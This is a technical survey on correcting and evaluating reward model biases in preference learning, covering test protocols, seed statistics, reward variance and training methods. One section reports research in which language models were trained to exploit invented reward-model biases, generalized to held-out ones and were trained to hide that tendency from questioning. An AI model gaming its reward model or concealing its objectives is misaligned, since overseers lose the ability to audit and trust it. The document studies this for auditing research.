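Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and found that none reported enough to establish success. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though two of these results came from the Lamparth team's own retests. Twelve others found that the quality of a policy's responses improved, but didn't report the effect on a stated list of other unwanted features. The remaining 13 didn't measure the quality of a policy's responses. None of the 30 measured confidence on a policy's responses, although a length penalty is likely to affect it.

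Because measurements are missing, developers can't determine from the published record which corrections are safe. A correction that wasn't measured may still have worked, and most of these works predate the standard the survey applies.

The two retests used best-of-n selection with the five reward models from the earlier study by Fein and colleagues. They tested that study's length projection and the older adjustment by Huang and colleagues, which subtracts a smooth curve of score against length. The table shows the correlation between length and score among responses to the same AlpacaEval prompt, and how often a judge that corrects for length preferred the corrected model's choice to the original model's.

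| Reward model | Correlation, original | After curve subtraction | Win rate | After projection | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.17 | 0.05 | 50.4% | 0.01 | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | 48.7% | −0.01 | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.13 | −0.07 | 50.1% | 0.09 | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.07 | −0.14 | 48.2% | 0.03 | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.09 | −0.23 | 51.2% | 0.04 | 51.8% |

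Curve subtraction works on pooled prompts, but within AlpacaEval prompts it left all four newer models favouring shorter answers. On GSM8K's maths questions, it left all five models favouring longer answers, and AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The researchers used the method's default strength, which its designers expect users to tune, so a tuned version might do better.

Even the correlation within prompts is a poor guide to quality. Curve subtraction gave Skywork-Qwen-0.6B the strongest preference for short answers in the table, but the win rate of its choices rose slightly. The projection moved AllenAI-Llama-8B's correlation almost to zero, and its win rate fell.

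### A protocol for testing a correction

Lamparth and colleagues recommend a set of checks that a developer can carry out in seven steps. Fixing the tolerances in advance and matching the KL divergence are additions to their list.

1. List the unwanted features before training anything. Include at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and add any biases that a search of the reward model has found. Record how you will measure each feature and true quality, and the largest change in each that you would accept.
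2. Estimate the correction on at least two audit sets from different sources, such as one that people labelled and one that a language model labelled. Record the size of each correction and the standard deviation of the scores before and after it.
3. Choose at least two reference policies from different model families. Record the average of every listed feature in their responses, and the correlations between the features.
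4. Optimize each reference policy against the original and the corrected scores, with best-of-n or a short reinforcement learning run. Use the same prompts and several seeds. Record β and the KL divergence of every policy from its reference, and compare policies at the same divergence.
5. Collect responses to new prompts from every policy. Record the change in each feature and in true quality, with confidence intervals, and count refusals separately. The judge of quality shouldn't use the same criteria as the reward model, because it would then reward the same faults.
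6. Assign one of the five outcomes to each combination of audit set and reference policy. Record every disagreement, since a correction that succeeds with one policy may fail with another.
7. If quality didn't improve, repeat the test with a quarter, half and three quarters of the correction. Record quality at each strength. If the outcome was "no effect", also record the KL divergence between the two trained policies, which shows whether the correction changed anything at all.

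The tolerances in the first step matter because the published rule is too lenient towards small studies. By default, it treats a change as zero if it is smaller than about two standard errors. If confidence really rises by 4 points and the standard error is 3, the rule will usually treat the rise as zero, and the correction may count as a success because the study was too small to detect the problem. A stricter rule would require the whole confidence interval to lie within a tolerance set in advance.

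Matching the divergence matters because a correction usually changes the spread of the scores, as the projections did. In the two-bias example, the standard deviation on the audit responses falls from 1.73 to 1.41. Lamparth and colleagues suggest scaling the corrected scores back up to the original spread. The policy's gain in accuracy would then be 1.22, just above the original 1.20, and the outcome would change from substitution to contaminated success. If both policies have the same KL divergence, the gain is 1.10 and the outcome is still substitution. The two methods disagree because the scores have a different spread on the audit responses than on the reference policy's own responses, so rescaling doesn't make the two policies move equally far.

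The partial corrections in the last step are meant to distinguish two causes of failure. If half the correction improves quality, the full correction was too strong. If no strength helps, Lamparth and colleagues infer that the correction removed something useful. Their own simplified model includes a third possibility. In the overcorrection row of the table of outcomes, length has no value in itself, but every partial correction lowers accuracy because the reference policy's longer answers tend to be more accurate.

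The main comparison uses two reward functions, two reference policies and four seeds, so it takes 16 training runs for each audit set. The researchers did their 12 runs on a single rented GPU, so this is affordable for small policies. Best-of-n needs no training, which makes it a sensible first check.

### When a policy acts on what it has read about reward models

The protocol attributes a difference between two policies to their reward models. But a policy can also learn to do things that its reward model never favoured, as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., Anthropic, 2025) showed. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit reward model biases. They invented 52 biases, including a preference for chocolate in recipes and a penalty for telling users to see a doctor, had a language model write documents that presented the biases as real research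 findings, and continued training Haiku on those documents.

The documents hardly changed the model's behaviour. The team next trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases, first on example responses and then by reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that had those biases. The simulated reward model neither rewarded nor penalised the other five, and the team removed example responses where those five could have applied. The model began to exploit those five anyway.

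Marks and colleagues tested whether the model had simply learned to copy any odd behaviour described in its documents. They gave it several news articles, one of which reported a new reward model bias, such as a preference for code blocks, and then asked about a different article. The model often followed the new bias in its answer, and did so more often when the bias was attributed to reward models than to other entities. This is good evidence that it had learned a general tendency to do whatever it had read that reward models rate highly.

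In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the work with Llama 3.3 70B and the same documents. They replaced the example responses and reinforcement learning with DPO on pairs of responses, one exploiting many of the biases and the other few. As in the original work, the model came to exploit the five held-out biases more. Training only on example responses generalized less well, so the training method seems to matter.

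Both teams also trained their models to hide this tendency. In the replication, an automated questioner could get the model to mention the biases before this training but almost never afterwards. Two indirect ways of prompting the original model still revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, but both rates were close to zero in the replication. Asking a policy to explain a behaviour is therefore not a reliable way to trace that behaviour to its reward model.

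The researchers made up the biases, and the rewards came from a simulation or a count of exploited biases, not from a model trained on human preferences. The results are therefore not evidence that real reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. They also don't show that ordinary training produces a tendency to exploit biases, because the documents stated each bias outright and the later training rewarded dozens of them. Real language models were probably trained on papers about length bias and sycophancy, but neither team tested whether that affects their behavior.

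Whenever a feature changes unexpectedly, the protocol needs an extra check of whether the reward model scores that feature higher, using counterfactual pairs made from the trained policy's own responses. If it doesn't, the change may come from a correlated feature, as in the length example, or from something the policy learned elsewhere. In either case, correcting the reward model's preference for the feature can't help, because there is no such preference.

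## Comparing training methods with the same tests

A developer can train a reward model differently so that the bias never develops, instead of correcting the finished model. To find out whether a new training method does this, the developer needs two sets of reward models that differ only in the method. Leaderboard comparisons don't meet this condition, because the models on them usually differ in base model and data as well.

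### What to hold fixed

Both methods should start from the same base model checkpoint and use the same preference pairs. Compute is harder to match. If the new method also scores several edited versions of each response, it uses more compute per step, so ordinary training should get extra steps to make up the difference. Both methods should also get the same amount of tuning. A developer who tries a dozen settings for the new method and one for the old will tend to find that the new method wins, even if the two are equally good.

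Each method also needs several seeds, since safety scores can vary by several points between seeds. The developer should compare biases between reward models with equal accuracy on held-out pairs, because a model that gave every response the same score would have no biases. Saving checkpoints throughout training lets the developer find models with matching accuracy.

The developer should also write down predictions that differ between the methods. These need to be more specific than "more robust", which developers claim of every new method. Suppose one method discourages a reward model from relying on formatting, and another averages the scores of five reward models built on the same base model. The first should shrink the bonus for lists without changing the bonus for unsourced quotations. The second should make scores less noisy but leave both bonuses roughly unchanged. If the first method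 also shrinks the bonus for quotations, its developers' explanation of how it works is probably incomplete.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer trains five reward models with the plain Bradley-Terry loss and five with a new method, then measures the bias strength for lists. The plain models average 0.80 points and the new ones 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.15 across seeds in each group. The calculation is

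standard error = 0.15 × √(2/5) = 0.095, and t = (0.80 − 0.55)/0.095 = 2.6.

With eight degrees of freedom, p is about 0.03, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.03 to 0.47. The new method seems to reduce the bias, but the reduction could be tiny. If lists were one of four attributes tested, the Bonferroni correction would raise p to 0.12, and the result would no longer be significant. If the true difference is 0.25, a test with five seeds per method will detect it only about 60% of the time, and reaching 80% takes seven seeds per method.

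The result may not hold once the scale of the scores is taken into account. Suppose the standard deviation of scores for different responses to the same prompt is 2.0 for the plain models and 1.4 for the new ones. Divided by these standard deviations, the biases are 0.40 and 0.39. The new method has only compressed all the scores, and a developer who lowered β to compensate would get the bias back.

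Now suppose the spreads are equal, but the plain models are right on 74% of held-out pairs and the new ones on 70%. The developer finds the earlier checkpoints where the plain models also reached 70% and measures a bias of 0.58 there. The difference in bias is down to 0.03, so most of the apparent improvement came from the new models learning less. If the new models had been more accurate, the developer would have a good reason to use them, but couldn't credit the lower bias to the proposed mechanism, since anything that improves learning in general might have the same effect.

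Finally, suppose the two sets of reward models are equally accurate, but policies trained against them write lists equally often. This doesn't refute the finding about the scores. With β at 1 and a reference policy that uses lists half the time, the optimal policies would use them 69% and 63% of the time. If only a fifth of the bias carries over to the policy, as in the experiment on private documents described earlier, the gap is about one percentage point, and ten policies are unlikely to reveal it. The developer can still say that one set of reward models is less biased, but has no evidence that users will notice. The developer may reasonably choose the cheaper method.

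### Can benchmark accuracy settle it?

Running a benchmark takes far less compute than training ten policies, so it would be useful if benchmark accuracy predicted which reward model is better to train against. For best-of-n sampling, accuracy is a good predictor of results. Malik and colleagues had the policy Tulu 3 8B SFT write 16 answers to each question from seven tests, covering mathematics, code, factual knowledge and other skills. Each of 113 reward models then chose one answer per question. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 average and the average result of its choices was 0.87. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports a similar result for mathematics and code with a different policy. Both results are encouraging, but choosing among 16 answers is mild optimization (a KL divergence of at most 1.8), and a high correlation is easier to get when the reward models range from very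 poor to very good than when they are close in quality.

Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO. The last column below shows the trained policy's average score on nine tests. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, trained on prompts like those used in PPO | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
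| Tulu-based, made weak on purpose with reversed labels | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Tulu-based, trained only on Skywork data | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The benchmark distinguished the terrible reward models from the decent ones but could not rank the decent ones. Across all 17, its correlation with the PPO result is 0.72, but removing the worst reward model, which scored 6.1, lowers it to 0.21. Among the nine in the first row, the correlation is slightly negative, and a 19-point range on the benchmark corresponds to barely one point after PPO.

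The three reward models in the last row had the highest benchmark scores and made the best choices among 16 answers, yet they barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues attribute this to lineage, meaning that the reward model and the policy should descend from the same model, and they found the same gap with a weaker KL penalty. Since the three models ranked the policy's own answers well, the problem may be the size of their score gaps, or responses that the policy started to write only during training. The table can't distinguish these explanations. It also includes only the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so any later decline is not visible. Malik and colleagues recommend applying a top-scoring reward model's recipe to one's own base model rather than downloading that reward model.

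### A test with human votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human judgments instead of benchmarks to compare policies trained with different reward models. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, then scored the responses with nine reward models. From each model's scores they built a preference dataset that paired the top-scoring response, as the preferred one, with another response at a randomly drawn rank, as the rejected one. They trained one policy on each dataset with DPO and put all nine on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two anonymous answers.

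After 12,190 votes, the policies' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for the untrained model. Four of the nine reward models produced no visible improvement, including the largest, at 340 billion parameters. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings. The best predictor was accuracy on a large set of human votes, and Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations.

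With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also examined 12 metrics in 12 domains before picking the best predictors, and some would have correlated well with nine ratings by chance. Testing the benchmark on new reward models would be fairer. The researchers limit their conclusion to this base model and to DPO.

### Accurate scores can still teach slowly

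The PPO results have a possible explanation in Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. Their argument concerns reward variance, which is how widely a reward model's scores vary across the responses that a given policy is likely to write. In a simplified policy that can adjust each response separately, basic reinforcement learning pushes each response up or down at the rate

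probability of the response × (its score − the policy's average score).

If two equally likely responses score 1 and 0, the rates are 0.25 and −0.25. If they score 0.51 and 0.50, the rates are 0.0025 and −0.0025. Both reward models rank the responses correctly, but training with the second takes about 100 times as long to have the same initial effect. Best-of-n would pick the same response under both.

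Multiplying all the scores by 100 would fix this example, but it wouldn't help if the reward model gives most texts widely different scores and gives similar scores to the ones this policy writes. Razin and colleagues therefore put all reward models on the same scale before comparing them. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller raises this minimum tenfold. They also prove that a reward model that works well for one policy can make training very slow for another.

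The test of the theory used five reward models trained for a Pythia policy with 2.8 billion parameters. The models differed in how much of their preference data came from the policy itself. ArmoRM acted as the true reward. A sixth reward model was made by squeezing ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order.

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
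|---|---|---|---|
| All data from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half the data from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| No data from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate ones. During the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the true reward of policies trained on imperfect rewards levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

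Across the six reward models, variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one epoch, while accuracy on the policy's responses correlated at −0.28. The negative figure depends heavily on the squeezed model, which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow. The other five rank in the same order on variance and on accuracy on the policy's responses, so comparing them can't establish which of the two matters. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance for every policy raised its own score the most, but it was inaccurate and didn't produce the highest true reward, so a reward model evidently needs both high variance and accuracy.

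### Further tests in 2026

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families against each of 13 reward models, with three runs per combination. ArmoRM again supplied the true reward. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The trends were similar when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 and when a GPT model judged the policies. With 13 reward models, even a correlation of 0.4 is hard to distinguish from zero.

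They explain the weak correlation by showing that some errors speed up learning. Suppose a policy writes an excellent response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and bad ones otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.44, so by the formula above the probability of the excellent response rises at a rate of 0.014 and that of the mediocre one at 0.372. The policy settles on the mediocre response and may stay there for a long time. A reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre response −1 is less accurate, but it prevents this because only the excellent response then becomes more likely.

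Shang and colleagues therefore tried a version of accuracy that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error when every rejected response scores below the policy's average for the prompt, because training won't reinforce such responses. This version usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation remained weak.

The two methods that use only a reward model's rankings, best-of-n and the DPO procedure of Frick and colleagues, gave correlations of 0.87 and 0.77. The two reinforcement learning studies, where the size of the score gaps also affects the policy, found far weaker correlations. The studies also differ in their policies and tasks, but the pattern fits the theory. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) claims that results on a benchmark that tests six kinds of preference separately correlate strongly with policy quality. The strength of that claim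 also depends on how many reward models it rests on and how the policies learned from them.

GRPO complicates the argument about variance because it divides each group's score differences by their standard deviation. Scores of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03 then have the same effect as 0, 1, 2 and 3. Evenly compressed scores therefore no longer slow training, but if differences of 0.01 are mostly noise, GRPO also turns that noise into a full-strength training signal. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) criticizes GRPO for this and proposes a reward model that takes its own uncertainty into account. The paper claims less reward hacking on three preference datasets.

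Reward spread also caused trouble in a recent production recipe for Beam, an open-weight model trained using GRPO with a generative reward model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), when the grader scored responses one at a time, the scores in each group covered only about a quarter of the available range. Taking the reward from the grader's preference probabilities caused the opposite problem, giving near-maximal rewards for trivial differences. The developers got better results by having the grader compare each response with a fixed one and choose among five levels. This is a developer's account of what worked, so it supports the view that spread matters in practice but doesn't isolate its effect.

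### Counterfactual training

Benchmark accuracy alone can't decide between training methods, so we also need to look at the controlled evidence for each. The plain Bradley-Terry loss is the natural baseline. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent comparison with it, and uses counterfactual pairs during training instead of afterwards.

Before training, simple rules produce edited versions of each preferred response. The rules strip out headings and bullets, cut repetition and filler, and replace confident or formulaic phrases with neutral ones. Edits to mathematics and code must preserve every number. During training, the current reward model scores the original and edited versions, and the method computes

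s = average change in the score gap + a penalty for each edit that reverses the ranking,

weight = max(0.1, 1 − s).

The weight multiplies the pair's Bradley-Terry loss. Suppose the preferred response scores 3 and the rejected one 1. If an edit lowers the preferred response to 2.7, s is 0.3 and the pair keeps 70% of its weight. If the edit lowers it to 1.5, the weight drops to the minimum of 0.1. The edited responses are never used as training examples.

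The method should help most when the wrong response has the more elaborate style, as in the Hard part of RM-Bench, and least when the right response does, as in the Easy part. It should also reduce biases towards length, formatting and tone, but there is no reason to expect it to affect sycophancy or invented quotations.

| Test | Qwen3-4B, plain | Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | Qwen3-8B, plain | Qwen3-8B, DynaCF |
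|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Easy | 91.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| RM-Bench, Normal | 74.4% | 78.2% | 76.6% | 78.0% |
| RM-Bench, Hard | 41.3% | 50.0% | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| RewardBench 2, safety | 73.3% | 79.4% | 78.9% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2, average | 63.5% | 66.1% | 67.9% | 68.0% |

The results match the prediction. A reward model that had merely switched to preferring plain text would have lost accuracy on the Easy part, but neither model lost a meaningful amount. Both arms of the comparison used the same base model and made one pass over the same data (HelpSteer3).

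Liu and colleagues report no repeated seeds, however. The seed measurements described earlier, which used a Llama-based model, imply that the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points for the RewardBench 2 average and 5.1 for safety. Gains of 2.6 and 6.1 points could therefore be luck, and the average for the 8B model didn't change. The gain of 8.7 points on the Hard part is more convincing, although seed variation on that test may be larger too.

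Better support comes from an experiment with the 4B model that varied how often the pair weights were updated. When the weights were calculated once before training, overall accuracy on RM-Bench was 66.4%, below the plain model's 69.0%. Accuracy rose with each increase in update frequency, reaching 73.1% with continuous updates. Six runs would fall in this order by chance once in 720 times. The result also rules out the idea that reducing the weight of some pairs helps regardless of which pairs are chosen.

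The comparison did not control for compute, as DynaCF needed 12 to 13% more than plain training. The team also compared settings such as warm-up length on the same benchmarks it used for the main results. The choice of warm-up probably matters little, since the average over three benchmarks was 2.1 points above plain training with even the worst one and 3.0 points above with the best. The conclusion that smaller reward models benefit more is less certain, because the two sizes also differed in the number of trainable weights and the maximum text length.

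Another concern is scale, because s is measured in raw points. Doubling every score would lower the weights without changing how much the model relies on formatting. The team found that scores shifted less with DynaCF when the responses were edited, but this could partly reflect smaller scores overall. The team also found fewer reversed rankings, which don't depend on scale. It did not train a policy against any of these reward models.

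### Keeping the language head

A new scoring head starts with random weights, so at first it sends more or less arbitrary corrections back through a network that took enormous amounts of text to train. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) keeps the layer that predicts the next token as a second head and trains the two together:

total loss = (1 − α) × preference loss + α × text-generation loss.

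The aim is to keep the hidden states useful for writing text, so that the scores generalize better to unfamiliar responses. This should also make the reward model keep more of the base model's values. The public reward models that kept a gap between their Llama and Gemma versions are consistent with this prediction, but their data differed too.

A controlled test would train reward models from both base models with α at zero and at the recommended value. Raising α also reduces the weight on the preference loss, so the test would need a third arm that multiplies the preference loss by 1 − α and leaves out the text-generation loss. This arm would show how much of any effect comes from the reduced weight alone.

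### Ensembles

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the results, by taking the average or the lowest score, or by subtracting a penalty when the members disagree. Averaging reduces the errors that members make independently. If each of k members has errors with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the error of the average has standard deviation

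σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

With σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, five members reduce the error to 0.77, and adding more can't reduce it below 0.71. A bias that all the members share doesn't shrink. If each member adds 0.8 points for a list, the average does too. Since the members don't disagree about those points, a penalty for disagreement won't reduce the bias.

The results from Eisenstein and colleagues, described earlier, fit this prediction. Ensembles reduced reward hacking without eliminating it, and they worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs, presumably because such members share fewer errors. An ensemble of five takes about five times as much compute to train and run as a single member, so a fair comparison is with one larger reward model that uses the same total compute, since increasing size alone reduced overoptimization in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

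Razin and colleagues suggest that an ensemble might also prevent slow training, because one member can separate responses that another scores alike. They didn't test this. An ensemble can help when the alternative is a single reward model with unusually flat scores, but on average it makes scores flatter. The variance of the average score is never higher than the average of the members' variances, and it is lower when members disagree.

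### Several labelled heads

A developer can in principle lower the weight on verbosity directly in a reward model that has several heads, such as ArmoRM. But related outputs tend to rise and fall together, so changing one weight may change more than one behaviour.

Frick and colleagues collected votes on policies trained with nine reward models, two of which are of this type. The policy trained with ArmoRM reached a rating of 1189 and the one trained with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward reached 1172, compared with 1178 for the untrained policy. These two reward models differ from the other seven in data, size and base model, so the ratings are no evidence for or against multiple heads. Fitting one overall head and 19 labelled heads to the same frozen hidden states would be a much better comparison and would take little compute. The labelled heads would still have an advantage, because they would be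 trained on extra ratings that an overall preference label doesn't contain.

### Explicit and implicit rewards

The cleanest comparison is between a scoring head and the implicit reward that DPO trains, because the two can share the same data, loss and language model and differ only in how they compute the score. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that implicit rewards tend to generalize worse, especially on data unlike the training data, and traced this to a heavier reliance on superficial token-level cues.

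Suppose, for example, that the preferred responses in the training data refuse harmful requests with "I can't help with that". An explicit reward model applies a scoring head to the final hidden state, which may be much the same for "That's something I won't do". An implicit reward adds up the changes in each token's probability, and training may have barely changed those probabilities for the second refusal. Rewording the preferred responses in a test set should therefore reduce an implicit reward's accuracy more than an explicit one's.

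This doesn't necessarily mean that DPO produces worse policies. In experiments by Malik and colleagues, a DPO policy trained on much the same preference data averaged 60.3 on the nine tests, while the best PPO policy, chosen from many checkpoints, averaged 60.7.

### Which tests each method has faced

The table compares each method with plain Bradley-Terry training. "None reported" means that the method's own paper contains no such test, and "not checked" means that a study may exist.

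| Method | Benchmark accuracy | Reliance on surface features | Repeated seeds | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaCF | Higher on most tests, level on RewardBench 2 for the 8B model | Lower under the method's own edits | None reported | None reported |
| Keeping the language head | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Ensembles | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Less reward hacking, but some remains |
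| Several labelled heads | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Two DPO policies, with data and base model not matched |
| Implicit rewards | Lower, especially on unfamiliar data | Higher | Not checked | About equal on nine tests, with tuning not matched |

One experiment could cover both tests missing for DynaCF. A team could train Qwen3-4B with five seeds per method, then optimize one policy against each of the ten reward models and compare the policies at the same KL divergence, following the protocol for bias corrections. The team should measure bias strengths with rewrites from a language model, because DynaCF's own rules would favour it, and include unsourced quotations as an attribute that the method shouldn't affect. A third arm could apply an edit such as BiasReducer's to the plain reward models, to test whether retraining achieves anything that changing w afterwards does not.
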